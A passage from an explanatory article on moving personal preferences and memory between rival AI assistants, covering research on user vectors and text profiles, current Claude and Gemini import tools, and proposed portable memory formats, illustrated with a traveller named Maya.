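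Shenfeld and colleagues and Eldagla and colleagues both point out that such models are never unique. If *V* is the matrix that defines the features and *w* is a user's vector of weights, replacing *V* with *VR* and every user's *w* with *R*⁻¹*w* leaves all the predictions unchanged, for any invertible matrix *R*. *R* can reorder the features, but it can also stretch or blend them. Two training runs can therefore produce incompatible vectors even within one company, on the same model and data. Bose and colleagues limit this freedom by requiring weights that are never negative and add up to one, but the order of the features is still arbitrary.

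The product *Vw* remains usable after such a change. It is a direction in the underlying model's embedding space, and when Eldagla and colleagues refitted the population's direction from ten random starts, the results were almost identical. Two companies that ran the same frozen embedding model could safely exchange *Vw*. For companies with different models, *Vw* is no more useful than *w*. An adapter has the same limitation, because it changes a particular matrix in a particular network.

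Losing the vector matters less if the preferences also exist in words. Hao and colleagues keep each preference as a short note and use the user vector only to decide which notes to retrieve. The vector works with only one embedding model, so it would be useless elsewhere, but the notes would still be readable. In their test, with 60 simulated users and 60 sessions each, the system completed 52.0% of tasks without the vector and 55.2% with it. It ran out of turns in 44% of sessions without the vector and 26% with it. A user who left this system would lose roughly that much performance until the new assistant had learned its own vector.

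### Making the numbers portable

One fix is for both companies to score answers with the same features. They can still use different models to write the answers, because a separate model can do the scoring. Shenfeld and colleagues used a small scorer to steer answers from ChatGPT. Barreto and colleagues had a scorer with 2 billion parameters choose among up to 40 answers from models with 9 and 27 billion, so the larger models never had to interpret a user vector. Simulated users preferred its choices to those of a scorer that wasn't personalized, and its advantage grew with the number of answers available.

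In principle, Maya's vector could go with her to any assistant that ran the same scorer, though nobody in these studies tried this between rival companies. The new assistant would have to write several candidate answers for each reply, and the company that owns it would depend on a scorer it could not improve without breaking everyone's vectors. Maya could also take only what the scorer's features can represent, so a vector for a scorer trained on writing style could not record a departure time.

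Companies would have to share the function that computes each feature, not just agree on the feature's name. Eldagla and colleagues gave two language models identical prompts to write pairs of texts that differed in a single named quality, then computed the direction of each quality in the same embedding space. The two models' directions for "formatting" had a cosine similarity of 0.93, where 1 means the same direction and −1 means opposite directions. The similarity was only 0.76 for "confidence" and −0.25 for "repetition", so a user who disliked repetition under one definition could appear to like it under the other.

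A second repair is to learn a translation between the two spaces, which the companies can estimate by both embedding the same few thousand texts. Suppose the new assistant's two features are the sum and the difference of the old ones. The answer (3, 1) becomes (4, 2), and the old weights (1, −2) now give it a score of 0 instead of 1. Converting the weights to (−0.5, 1.5) restores the correct score.

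That conversion is exact because the relationship between the features is exact. Between two real models it would be approximate, and none of the experiments above moved a person's vector into a second model's space. Shared tastes account for nearly all the accuracy on PRISM and Community Alignment, so a translation could erase everything individual about Maya and still score well on overall accuracy. A better test would compare her translated vector with a stranger's. Eldagla and colleagues made this comparison within a single space. A user's own vector beat another user's by 40 percentage points on planted tastes, but the two did about equally well on the real data. The researchers also found that the population direction from PRISM did worse than an off-the-shelf reward model on Community Alignment, so preferences learned in one setting can fail in another even when the coordinates match.

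Adapters need a different kind of conversion. Trans-LoRA, a method for moving adapters between models, trains a fresh adapter on the new model with synthetic examples instead of translating the old matrices. It was designed for tasks such as reasoning and coding, so its success there doesn't show that it would preserve one person's tastes. But the same idea suits user vectors, because two systems' vectors for the same user can differ in every coordinate and still produce the same predictions. Maya's old assistant could use her vector to pick one flight from each of, say, 50 pairs, and the new one could fit its own weights to those choices. This requires the old provider to cooperate, and it would reproduce any mistakes in the old vector.

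Her original choices are a better source where they exist. They are dated, so a new assistant could give less weight to bookings from before March, and they don't depend on the old company's assumptions about her mistakes. Given what Wang and colleagues found, the new assistant would need to fit weights to these choices rather than paste them into its context. It would also need the options she rejected, because a booking history that lists the $420 flight but not the $380 flight at 7 a.m. contains no comparison.

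## Preferences written as text

A sentence such as "Maya wants departures after 9 a.m." doesn't rely on coordinates that a new model could misinterpret. Any assistant can take it as input, even one whose weights are secret. Ju, Qiu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Self-supervised User Profile Generation for Personalization* that the input is the only thing a user can adapt with such models. Maya can also read the sentence and correct it if it is wrong, which she couldn't do with a list of 32 weights.

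Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Text as a Universal Interface for Transferable Personalization*, make the fullest case for text as the common format. They add that a model can take over an existing summary and revise it as new choices come in, so a new assistant can import a profile much as it would update its own. Nam, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to summarize user information for personalized reinforcement learning from human feedback*, prefer text partly because compressing rich text into a vector can lose detail and make predictions worse.

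A text profile, a natural-language summary of a user's preferences, also compresses the record. Any model can read it, but it may omit or misstate information needed for the next decision.

### Training a model to write profiles

When Liu and colleagues asked a model to summarise a user's history, the summary was often too generic or focused on only one aspect of the person. So they trained a model, AlignXplore+, to write profiles. The model takes a history as a list of choices, each with a context *c*, an option *p* that the user picked and an option *n* that the user passed over.

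The first stage of training needs good profiles to imitate, and a larger model, Qwen3-32B, produces them in three steps:

1. It generates several summaries. For each one, it sees the user's early history and a later choice she faced, but not which option she took, and it describes the preferences that bear on that choice.
2. It tries to predict the choice from the summary alone. The researchers discard the summary if the prediction is wrong.
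3. It merges the surviving summaries into one profile, which the researchers keep only if it predicts at least 80% of the choices they check it against.

This gave about 540,000 examples. The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which AlignXplore+ writes profiles of its own and earns a reward for each. The immediate reward for a profile *P* is

*r*(*P*) = *p*ₘ(*p* ≻ *n* | *P*, *c*)

This is the probability that a second model *M*, given the profile and the context, assigns to the option the user really chose. A profile should also be a good starting point for later updates. AlignXplore+ therefore writes *G* profiles from the early history, takes one of them at random, and writes *G* updated versions, *P*′₁ to *P*′_G, using the later history. An early profile's total reward is

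*R*(*P*ᵢ) = *r*(*P*ᵢ) + γ · (1/*G*) Σⱼ *R*(*P*′ⱼ)

For an updated profile, *R* is just its immediate reward. For an early profile, γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the updates' rewards count. If an early profile scores 0.7, the updates average 0.8 and γ is 0.5, the total is 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 1.1. As printed, the formula gives every early profile the same bonus, although the updates were made from only one of them. The bonus still seems to help, since accuracy on one test fell from 73.7% to 71.0% without it when the model built its profiles in two steps.

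Neither reward measures whether a profile is true, so a false statement about the user does not lower either reward as long as *M* still picks the right option.

### Profiles against raw history

An alternative to a profile is to give the new assistant the user's whole history. Liu and colleagues compared the two with Qwen3-8B as the reader, and it did better with the profile on seven of nine tests. Their main table on transfer between models compares only profiles by different writers, but the appendix also has results for raw history. Each cell below gives a reader's accuracy with raw history, then with an AlignXplore+ profile. Every question has two options, so guessing would score 50%.

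| What the reader predicts | Qwen3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred forum replies (AlignX) | 59.6 → 75.0 | 53.0 → 73.9 | 68.5 → 69.9 |
| News articles opened (MIND) | 63.0 → 71.4 | 52.6 → 68.1 | 63.9 → 73.4 |
| Preferred style of answer (P-Soups) | 42.3 → 86.3 | 40.2 → 73.7 | 83.7 → 83.2 |
| Films chosen (MovieLens) | 88.6 → 75.8 | 91.3 → 74.0 | 85.3 → 77.8 |

The third row explains much of the profile's advantage. With the raw history, both Qwen models did worse than guessing, so the history misled them. GPT-OSS-20B scored 83.7% from the same kind of history, so the information was there. The profile helped the weaker models by stating preferences they couldn't infer themselves. Wang and colleagues' models similarly failed to learn from pasted choices which option a person had liked.

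With GPT-OSS-20B as the reader, raw history scored higher than the profile on five of the eight tests. Its average is lower only because it scored 21.9% on a test built from long conversations. Without that test, raw history averages 79.2% and the profile 78.0%. Today's leading assistants are far stronger than GPT-OSS-20B, so apart from the lower cost, they would probably gain even less from having a smaller model condense the history for them.

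All three readers predicted film choices better from raw history than from a written profile. A profile that reduces a list of titles to "mainstream thrillers and comedies" probably drops details that distinguish one thriller from another.

A poorly written profile can be less useful than the history it summarises. When GPT-OSS-20B read profiles it had written itself, without any special training, it scored 47.4% on forum replies, against 68.5% with the raw history. A new assistant may therefore do worse with the old assistant's response to "summarise what you know about me" than with a folder of old chats.

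### From conversations to news, and back

Maya's new assistant might use her travel preferences to plan a dinner or pick her reading. Liu and colleagues tested this kind of transfer between forum replies and news. Profiles that AlignXplore+ wrote from forum replies predicted news choices 74.9% of the time, but profiles from news clicks predicted forum replies only 51.1% of the time, which is close to guessing. The researchers attribute the difference to clicks containing less information, because a click shows only the topic someone chose to read about, while a conversation can also show what they think about it.

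That explanation is plausible, but the test did not follow one person from forum to news, because the two datasets have no users in common. The researchers turned each user's history into an embedding, found the 1,000 most similar pairs across the datasets, and swapped the choices to be predicted within each pair. So the 74.9% measures how well one person's profile predicts the news choices of a stranger with similar interests. Profiles of people's own clicks scored lower on the ordinary news test, at 71.4%. The two samples differ, so the gap may mean little, but a score that depended on individual taste should fall when the profile comes from someone else. Shared topics more likely explain the result. How the profiles were written still mattered, since those from the untrained Qwen3-8B scored only 57.9%.

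### Accurate predictions from a false profile

Liu and colleagues also print the profiles that several models wrote about one member of a US political forum. Qwen3-8B listed gun control among the user's main concerns, although the user had not picked the reply about it. An earlier version of AlignXplore concluded that the user rejects humour and emotion, which the researchers call untenable because the user had picked several witty and emotional replies.

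AlignXplore+ made nearly the same mistake. Given only the replies the user had chosen, it generated a profile of someone "comfortable with sharp, sarcastic criticism" of Donald Trump. When the researchers added the rejected replies and some film choices, it generated a profile of someone who favours "serious, non-emotional analysis" over humour. An assistant given the second profile would leave out the sarcasm this person enjoys, even if the profile scored well at predicting which news stories to show.

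Because these are sentences, the user could spot "gun control" and delete it. She would have to read the profile first, though.

### When only one model can use the words

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *POPI*, train a writer on how well a reader can use its summaries. For a request *x*, a summary *z*, the answer *y*⁺ that the user preferred and the answer *y*⁻ that she rejected, the writer's reward is

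log σ(β[log(π(*y*⁺|*x*,*z*) / π₀(*y*⁺|*x*)) − log(π(*y*⁻|*x*,*z*) / π₀(*y*⁻|*x*))])

Here π is the probability that the reader writes an answer when it has the summary, π₀ is the probability that a fixed reference model writes it without the summary, β is a constant, and σ is the function from the Bradley–Terry model. The reward is high when the summary makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely.

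Training shortened the writer's summaries from 536 tokens (words or parts of words) to 53 in ELIX, a test where users want science explained at one of five educational levels. The raw history was 3,175 tokens long. GPT-4o compared the reader's answers with and without personal information, and judged that the answers using the short summaries suited the user better 63.8% of the time. An untrained writer instructed to be brief reached only 47.5%, so brevity alone doesn't explain the result.

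Chen and colleagues next gave the summaries to eight models that had not been used in the training, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o-mini. Averaged over the eight, answers with the trained summaries won 70.8% of the time on ELIX, against 63.1% with raw history. For reviews, the figures were 79.9% and 62.9%. Results varied considerably between models. DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model for its time, did better on ELIX with the raw history (79.4%) than with the summary (70.9%). In role-play, where each user's few recorded choices were only weakly related to the persona the judge used, Claude's answers won only 37.6% of the time with the summary, so it would have done better with no information about the user.

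Chen and colleagues kept the reader fixed while training the writer. A further experiment showed that training both can make the summaries less useful to a reader that wasn't trained with the writer. Using a smaller model for both roles, they trained the writer and the reader in alternation, so that each could adapt to the other. The summaries grew from about 223 tokens to 2,048. With these summaries, the retrained reader won 54.6% of comparisons, but the original, untrained reader won only 17.0%, compared with 52.5% when it used summaries from the normal procedure.

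Writing a profile in words doesn't guarantee that another model can use it. A company that trained its memory writer and its assistant together could end up with profiles that work badly with other assistants, even if it didn't mean to lock users in.

Joint training doesn't always have this effect. Nam and colleagues also train two models on each other's output. One writes summaries of users, and the other is a reward model that uses the summaries to score answers. Their project page, *Preference Learning Using Summarization (PLUS)*, reports that GPT-4o could use the summaries without further training, and that its answers with them beat its default answers by 72% to 28%. It is unclear why the two outcomes differ, so it makes sense to test profiles on models that had no part in the training. Earlier, in *RLPF* (2024), summaries from a model trained with prediction rewards beat those from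 a model without that training in 16 of 19 tests on new tasks and datasets.

### What a good score can leave out

Rewarding profiles for prediction encourages padding. Ju and colleagues reward a profile if it helps a judge model pick out the user's later activity from other people's. They also reward it if a piece of that activity helps the judge pick out the user's profile from other people's. They point out that a profile writer with no length limit soon adds boilerplate that makes almost anything the user does next look plausible, so they penalise long profiles. The second part of the reward discourages generic descriptions, but it also favours profiles that single a person out, which is awkward when the user is about to give the profile to another company.

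Their results also show that, on three tests that asked a model to write as the user would, the user's last 15 texts worked slightly better than any kind of profile. The old texts contain the style that a profile can only describe. Maya's new assistant would imitate her emails better from a few examples than from a note saying she writes "warmly but briefly".

A writer must also decide how much evidence a preference needs. The summariser in *Learning to Adapt Cross-Domain Preferences via Meta-LoRA for LLM Personalization* (2026) keeps mainly preferences with repeated support, along with explicit negative constraints, and drops incidental topics. This would guard against the complaint "I only asked you one time." But a writer that required repetition for every preference would lose Maya's 9 a.m. limit, which she stated once and should not have to repeat.

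### Learning rules by asking

Hyk and Saisubramanian (2026), in *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making*, get such limits by asking the user. Their system, CLIPR, starts with sample tasks that don't include the user's preferred answers. It identifies how the available options differ, such as hot or cold drinks, and asks the user about any differences she hasn't yet settled. When it rates its information as sufficient, or runs out of questions, it turns the conversation into a numbered list of rules.

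CLIPR then watches how often the rules lead to the right decision. If *a* is its accuracy on the latest batch of tasks, and μ and *s* are the mean and standard deviation of its accuracy so far, it looks into the matter when

μ − *a* > α*s*

With α at 1.5, as in most of the experiments, it ignores ordinary ups and downs. After a larger drop, it may ask the user another question and rewrite the rules. It adopts the new rules only if they do at least as well as the old ones on the decisions she has judged since the last change.

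Hyk and Saisubramanian gave each of four models (Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-nano) the rules that the others had learned. Many rules worked unchanged, and some models did better with another model's rules than with their own, though the results varied with the task and the pair of models. The models come from Anthropic and OpenAI, which compete directly, so this experiment is the closest of these to Maya's change of assistant. However, Claude Opus 4.6 simulated the user from a fixed list of preferences, and real users are less consistent.

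The CLIPR paper also reports a study in which 30 people, aged 18 to 30, tried CLIPR and two older methods on kitchen and household decisions. GATE asks open-ended questions and keeps the whole transcript instead of turning it into rules. CIPHER infers preferences from the corrections a user makes. On tasks like those in the samples, CLIPR chose correctly 84.0% of the time, GATE 69.5% and CIPHER 61.4%. On less familiar tasks, the scores were 87.3%, 85.3% and 80.5%, and CLIPR's lead over GATE was not statistically significant. All but one participant agreed that CLIPR's rules represented their preferences accurately.

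The comparison with GATE is the most relevant to format because CLIPR and GATE both begin with a conversation. It favours rules, but not decisively. Only CLIPR could correct itself later, so part of its lead may come from the extra feedback. With a simulated user and 15 rounds of questions, GATE did slightly better than CLIPR on the familiar tasks (100% against 94.6%). The study also held one preference profile fixed across the three methods, so it tested how well each recovers a known profile but not how well it handles preferences that change.

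Rules can also distort preferences. In one published excerpt, a participant asks for no caffeine after 2 p.m., but CLIPR's rule forbids it "after lunch", which leaves unclear whether she can have coffee at 1 p.m. She also mentions that she is on a diet, but the rule about healthy snacks leaves out that reason, so another agent would have no basis for dropping the rule when the diet ends.

CLIPR assumes that preferences don't change while it is in use, and Hyk and Saisubramanian leave more complex conditional preferences to future work. CLIPR's safeguard against bad updates could keep an outdated rule in place. If Maya says in March that early flights are fine again, CLIPR would test the new rule on her February decisions, which contradict it, and might reject it.

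### Maya's profile in two forms

Suppose Maya's old assistant writes her profile as a paragraph: "Maya values comfort when she travels. She likes aisle seats and later departures, will pay up to $600, and appreciates brevity." Every clause has some basis in her record. The same record could instead become four rules:

1. Book nothing that leaves before 9 a.m. Condition: all flights. Reason: recovering from surgery. Source: Maya said so. Expires: March.
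2. Prefer aisle seats. Condition: flights. Reason: unknown. Source: inferred from two bookings. Expires: unknown, so confirm with her.
3. Expect her to pay up to $600. Condition: fares. Reason: unknown. Source: inferred. Expires: unknown, so confirm with her.
4. Keep answers short. Condition: chat only. Reason: none given. Source: Maya said so. Expires: never.

A new assistant that took each version at its word would make different decisions.

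| Decision | With the paragraph | With the rules |
|---|---|---|
| February: $380 at 7 a.m. or $420 at 10 a.m. | Weighs comfort against $40 | Books 10 a.m. |
| April: the same two flights | Weighs comfort against $40 | Books 7 a.m. |
| An aisle seat costs $40 extra | Pays | Asks Maya first |
| A $590 fare is slightly more convenient than a $390 one | May book it as within budget | Asks before spending the extra $200 |
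| Drafting her insurance claim | Keeps it brief | Includes every relevant detail |

The first two rows show the problem most clearly. The paragraph gives the assistant no reason to decide differently in February and April, so whichever flight it picks will be wrong in one of those months. None of these studies compared prose with rules that have a source and an expiry date, so how much such rules would help is unknown.

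The fuller version also reveals more. Chen and colleagues call readability double-edged because users can inspect a summary and remove things from it, but whatever remains reaches the other company in plain words. If Maya changes the reason in the first rule to "medical", the new assistant still receives a firm limit that ends in March, without any mention of her surgery.

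## How memory is moved between rival assistants

As of late 2026, Maya can't yet send her four rules to a rival assistant in a form that reliably keeps their sources and end dates. She can instead ask her old assistant to describe her and paste the answer into the new one, or download her old chats and upload them. Several people and companies have proposed file formats for memory, but Claude still imports pasted text, and Gemini imports pasted text and chat archives.

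### Asking the old assistant for a list

Claude's import tool supplies a prompt for Maya to give her old assistant, which Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude* reproduces in full. It is a request for every stored memory and anything else the assistant has learned from past chats, with dates where available. The list should cover her standing instructions, personal details, projects, tools and preferences, including any corrections she has made. The old assistant should keep her own words where possible and not "summarize, group, or omit any entries". Maya then pastes the answer into Claude, which extracts the key information and saves it as separate entries. Users on every plan can do this on the web or in the desktop app.

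Shanklin's guide suggests that people leaving ChatGPT turn memory on if it was off, then wait a few hours. It also suggests switching to Thinking mode for a more thorough summary. Unlike an ordinary database export, which returns the same records every time, the summary is written by a model, so a different setting or a second attempt may produce a different list.

When a user moves a profile into Claude, the old assistant writes a list of entries and Claude selects which ones to save. Either model can drop or change an entry. Claude's memory is designed to focus on work, and Anthropic warns that it may not keep imported personal details unrelated to work, so Maya's preference for aisle seats could be lost. The record of her surgery could also be lost if Claude's default against saving health topics applies to imports.

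The prompt doesn't call for an entry's source, its expiry date or the tasks it applies to. Maya's 9 a.m. rule has the best chance of being transferred intact, because she stated it herself and the prompt favours her exact words. "Prefers aisle seats" will arrive with at most a date, and nothing will show Claude that it is a guess.

Maya has to check the transfer herself. The prompt ends by asking the old assistant to confirm that the list is complete, but a model that has overlooked an entry may well overlook it again. In Claude, she can see what arrived by reading the new entries in the memory panel or pressing a button that starts a chat asking what Claude has learned. To find missing entries, she has to compare the new entries with the pasted list, and the pasted list with the old assistant's own memory page. Anthropic calls the feature experimental and says Claude may not always incorporate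 what users import.

Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps* describes nearly the same steps for Gemini, except that Gemini starts a new chat with the pasted text and takes the details from that chat. In April 2026, Google offered this import option only to adults with personal accounts, and not in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom.

To move her memories out of Claude, Maya can ask it to write them out verbatim or copy them from the settings page, which shows the exact text Claude is given. The settings page is safer because no model rewrites the text. She can then paste the list into a ChatGPT conversation and ask it to remember the contents, though ChatGPT chooses the wording of each entry. *換AI不用重教一次！* (roughly, "Change AI without teaching it all over again"; 蘇, 2026), a Taiwanese guide from September, covers transfers in both directions between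 Claude and ChatGPT, including chats and Skills, which are saved instructions for particular tasks. It also covers the limits that come with different plans, devices and accounts.

### Uploading the old conversations

Google's *Make the switch*, the launch post for Gemini's import tools, also introduced uploads of complete chat histories, and Google was still promoting both methods on 19 November (*ICYMI*, 2026). Users download an archive from ChatGPT or Claude and upload the ZIP file, which can be up to 5 GB, to Gemini. Processing can take a day, and then they can search the old chats and continue them in Gemini. Tech and Social Cohesion's newsletter article *How to Divorce Your Chatbot* (2026) reports that Meta also accepts chat files from other services, while Claude takes a memory summary instead.

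Unlike a pasted list of the old assistant's conclusions, an archive contains the evidence for them. Maya's archive would include her two booking confirmations and the chat in which she complained about a middle seat, from which Gemini could infer how much aisle seats matter to her. An archive may suit a capable model, since Liu and colleagues' strongest reader did better with raw history on most tests.

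The archive has gaps too, such as chats Maya has deleted and emails the old assistant could search. It also includes the old assistant's replies, so the new assistant may mistake a suggestion she never accepted for her choice.

If an upload is interrupted, Gemini notifies the user that some chats may be incomplete, and she has to delete the import and start again. Imported chats have their own icon, and she can delete a single chat or a whole upload. Uploading a newer archive adds the new conversations and overwrites the ones she imported before. These Google safeguards don't test what Gemini concludes from the chats, so Maya would have to ask it about her seats and flight times to check.

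An archive also reveals far more than a list. Maya's list has four entries, but her archive might include years of messages about her family and colleagues. Everything in the archive comes under the new company's terms, and Google uses imported chats to improve its services, including by training AI models.

### Choosing what to leave behind

Maya could edit a pasted list in a minute, but she is unlikely to read years of chats before uploading them. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an American digital rights organisation, has built an open-source tool called Selective Memory to help filter them. It reads an export from ChatGPT or Claude and uses simple keyword and pattern rules to flag conversations that may be sensitive, such as those about health, money or location. Maya chooses which conversations to keep and what to redact, then saves a clean file for the new service. The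 program runs on her own device, so she can clean the archive without showing it to another company.

Keyword rules are easy to inspect, but they match words, not meanings. They would probably flag a chat where Maya mentions surgery but could miss one where she says only that she can't lift a suitcase until spring. Tech and Social Cohesion adds that what counts as sensitive varies by place. In Goma or Aleppo, a chat that reveals someone's religion, ethnicity or part in a protest could put them in danger, as could a readable archive on their phone at a checkpoint. Because the code is open, local groups could add their own rules. For now, the tool is awkward to use because people have to install Python and review conversations one by one.

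Leaving things out can also make the profile less accurate. If Maya removes the whole chat about her surgery, she may remove her only mention of the 9 a.m. rule, when redacting one word would have been enough. A tool that flags whole conversations can't make that choice for her. CDT calls Selective Memory "a demonstration to prompt action from prominent AI companies", and the obvious place for such a step is in those companies' own export and import pages.

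### Portable Memory

The proposed formats replace the pasted answer with structured records. Kryvoblotskyi and colleagues at the software company MacPaw published one such format, Portable Memory, on 6 July 2026. Its export is a folder whose name ends in ".mem". The folder contains plain text files with one record per line, a manifest that lists the contents, and a checksum for each file. Maya could read the files in a text editor without an account at either company.

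The format has 15 standard record types. An episode is a dated piece of information. Entities are people, companies and places, and edges are the links between them. Resources are documents, which the system can split into chunks. Other types include facts, procedures and scopes. There is also a type for passwords and similar secrets, which holds details of the encryption but never the secret itself. In Maya's case, each booking confirmation might be a resource, and "Prefers aisle seats" a fact.

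When a new fact replaces an old one, the bundle keeps both. If Maya says in March that early flights are fine again, the 9 a.m. rule stays in the bundle next to its replacement. A new assistant can then see which rule is current, and anyone investigating a February booking can look up the rule that applied at the time.

The types also rank the records by importance. A core profile block holds the few things that should be in every prompt, most other records are used only when a search finds them, and some are marked as archived. If the 9 a.m. rule is in a core block, the new assistant can give it more weight than an old restaurant search. However, the new assistant also inherits any mistakes in the old assistant's ranking.

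Portable Memory treats the original text as the authoritative copy and has the receiving system rebuild any embeddings. This avoids transferring vectors that only one model can interpret, but searches may still give different results because two embedding models can rank the same records differently. A note about Maya's seats might come up in one assistant and not in the other, although both have it.

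Kryvoblotskyi and colleagues illustrate the rule about unknown data with a record that has a field called "vendorScore", set to 0.92. The format doesn't define that field, but an importer has to keep it and include it in the next export. This helps a user who later returns to her first assistant or moves on to a third, but the assistant in between stores the number without a definition of what it measures. If Maya's old provider marked inferences with a field of its own, the new one could preserve the mark and still treat her preference for aisle seats as something she had said.

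#### Making two programs write the same bytes

A checksum is a short code computed from a file's bytes. Changing even one byte changes the code, which helps detect damage but causes false alarms when two programs write the same record differently. One might write a number as `1.0` and another as `1`. Portable Memory therefore prescribes a single way of writing everything, called canonical serialisation. Field names go in sorted order, there are no unnecessary spaces, times are in whole seconds, and numbers take their shortest form.

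Developers can test their programs against 26 test vectors. Each gives an input, the exact bytes the program should write, and the checksum of those bytes. In one, the input is `{"a":1.0}` and the correct output is `{"a":1}`. MacPaw's Python and Swift versions pass all 26, and each can import a bundle from the other and export it again without changing a byte. But the same people wrote both versions, so they could have misread the specification the same way in each, or overlooked an ambiguity that would confuse an outsider.

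A bundle can also carry a digital signature, which shows who issued it. A checksum alone can't do that, since anyone who changes a file can compute a new checksum to match.

#### Making deletions last

If Maya deletes a chat about her surgery and later imports a backup she made before the deletion, an ordinary import would bring the chat back. Portable Memory records each deletion as a "tombstone", which identifies the deleted record and lists everything the system removed along with it, such as derived facts and cached embeddings. Importers apply all tombstones before they add any records, so the old copy can't be restored. MacPaw tested this with an outdated bundle that still contained deleted entries.

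ChatGPT and Claude keep inferences after the chats they came from are deleted. Under Portable Memory's rule, if "Prefers aisle seats" came only from the two booking confirmations, deleting those confirmations would also delete the preference.

Kryvoblotskyi and colleagues call this verifiable deletion, and a tester with access to a system can check whether the listed items are gone. Maya can't check this from the file, because the company that carried out the deletion also supplies the list and will leave out any backup it has forgotten. A tombstone also doesn't affect the copy at her old provider unless that provider imports the tombstone.

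The format's conformance badge also depends on how a product handles deletion. At level L0, a product can export a valid bundle. L1 requires it to import and merge bundles without losing anything or creating duplicates. L2, the minimum for the badge, requires deletions to reach everything derived from the deleted record. L3 adds an audit trail and signed tombstones.

#### What its authors leave unsolved

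Kryvoblotskyi and colleagues acknowledge that one company controls the format and that only one product used it in July 2026, MacPaw's own memory system Mnemos. They promise to hand the specification to a neutral body once others have implemented and adopted it. Converters can turn ChatGPT's chat export, Claude's memory files and records from Mem0 into Portable Memory, so Maya could get her data into a bundle without her old provider's help, but she would still need a new assistant that accepts one.

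The format still has no settled rule for which edit to keep if Maya changes the same entry on her phone and her laptop before they synchronise. It also lacks an access-control layer that would let her share her travel preferences with an agent but withhold her medical ones. The guarantee of identical bytes covers only the kinds of data MacPaw has tested, which exclude very large whole numbers and some unusual characters in field names.

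### Other proposed formats

*Portable Agent Memory*, by Ravindran, focuses on provenance. Each entry's identifier is a hash, a code computed from its content, and entries link to the ones they came from. If somebody altered one of Maya's booking confirmations, its hash would change and the link from "Prefers aisle seats" would break. This exposes tampering, but it can't show whether two bookings were enough evidence for the preference. The protocol also adapts recalled text to the model that will read it, and its demonstration moves memories between GPT-4, Claude, Gemini and Llama. It is separate from *Portable AI Memory (PAM)*, a format by Gines (2026) with the same initials.

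*Memory Interchange Bundle Format for AI Agents* (Minh, 2026) defines AIMEM, which puts a user's whole memory into one document in JSON, a common text format for structured data. *The ApertoMemory Format* (Ferro, 2026) focuses more on secrecy. The user's device encrypts and signs every memory before sending it, so a company that only stores the file can't read it, although the assistant that uses the memory can.

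*memorywire* (Munirathinam, 2026) standardises memory commands rather than a file. An agent uses the same five commands (remember, recall, forget, merge and expire) whichever memory tool it is built on. It is for developers who build agents on tools such as Mem0 and Letta, so it would help Maya only indirectly.

The Data Transfer Initiative (DTI), which works with technology companies on moving personal data, has a schema for conversations. It grew out of an export feature for Pi, a chatbot from the company Inflection. In *An inflection point for personal AI portability* (2024), DTI named import tools as the next thing to encourage. DTI says it released the data model with Inflection (*A turning point for AI portability*, 2026), and the schema is openly published (*Open infrastructure*). One of DTI's principles in *AI & Data Portability* is that users should also be able to move personal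 data that a service uses to customise its behaviour. This would include saved memories, although the schema is for chat histories.

| Format | What it carries | What it records about an entry's origin and lifespan | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portable Memory | 15 record types, plus deletions | Type of source, confidence, earlier versions | MacPaw's proposal, used in its own product |
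| *Portable Agent Memory* | Events, knowledge, skills, current tasks, identity and preferences | Links to the entries it came from | Open-source protocol with a Python toolkit |
| AIMEM | Eight memory types, links, optional embeddings | System that produced it, date created; no expiry field | Internet-Draft by Minh, expires 16 December 2026 |
| ApertoMemory | Encrypted facts, events and procedures | Signer, software used, confidence, dates; expiry date not enforced | Internet-Draft by Ferro, expires 23 January 2027 |
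| memorywire | Commands for four memory types | Source, confidence, expiry date | Version 0 draft, with adapters for five storage systems |
| DTI's conversation schema | Messages, context and metadata | The conversation itself | Openly published, first released with Inflection |

Individuals submitted both Internet-Drafts to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards. Neither draft is an IETF standard, and each lapses after six months unless its author renews or replaces it. Munirathinam hopes to submit memorywire to the IETF too, but has made no commitment. A proposal for a group on agent memory at the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets standards for the web, is also at an early stage.

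The formats' own authors wrote most of the working software. ApertoMemory has Python and TypeScript implementations, and both pass its 14 test vectors. Six of these require the software to reject a forged or damaged entry. Those tests matter because an earlier version of the format didn't tie a signature to the author it named, so an attacker could sign an entry with one key and attribute it to somebody else. The current version fixes this flaw, but nobody has independently audited the whole design.

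Munirathinam ran 16 tests on each of memorywire's five adapters. Of the 80 results, 68 were passes, 12 were skips and none were failures. But a shared set of commands can't add abilities that the underlying tool lacks. Cognee, one of the five systems, doesn't expose its internal record numbers through its public interface, so another program can't delete one particular memory. Letta has only a list of tags for extra structured data, so a record with separate fields for source, confidence and expiry may lose some of that detail.

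The formats also handle embeddings differently. Minh allows a bundle to include them if it names the model that produced them. A receiving system without that model may discard them, but it must report this and must not silently replace them with embeddings from another model. In Portable Memory, the receiver routinely makes new ones. Both Minh and Ferro warn that someone can partly reconstruct a text from its embedding, so a bundle that left out Maya's note about surgery but kept its embedding could still reveal some of what the note said.

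#### What would happen to Maya's March date

The expiry fields in the table are useful only if the receiving system acts on them. ApertoMemory reserves a field for an expiry date but warns that no current implementation uses it. Maya's 9 a.m. rule could therefore have the correct expiry date in March and still reappear in April.

AIMEM would instead let outdated preferences persist, because it has no expiry field and forbids systems from silently deleting or replacing preferences in the background. Minh supports the ban because losing what a user has said about herself is worse than losing an incidental fact. The ban would protect Maya's one clear statement from automatic clean-up, but it would also keep the rule in place after she has recovered, unless she deletes it or the assistant tells her that it is making the change. To comply, OpenAI's dreaming process would have to notify users when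 it deletes or replaces a preference.

Similarly, guesses can be mistaken for facts. In memorywire, an entry's confidence is a number from 0 to 1, and the default is 1. If an import program omits the number for the guess "Prefers aisle seats", the entry is treated as certain. ApertoMemory requires the number, but its trust label depends on whose key signed the entry. Maya's own software signs entries for her, so anything it infers would get the label "self", just like a preference she typed in.

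### Identical bytes, different bookings

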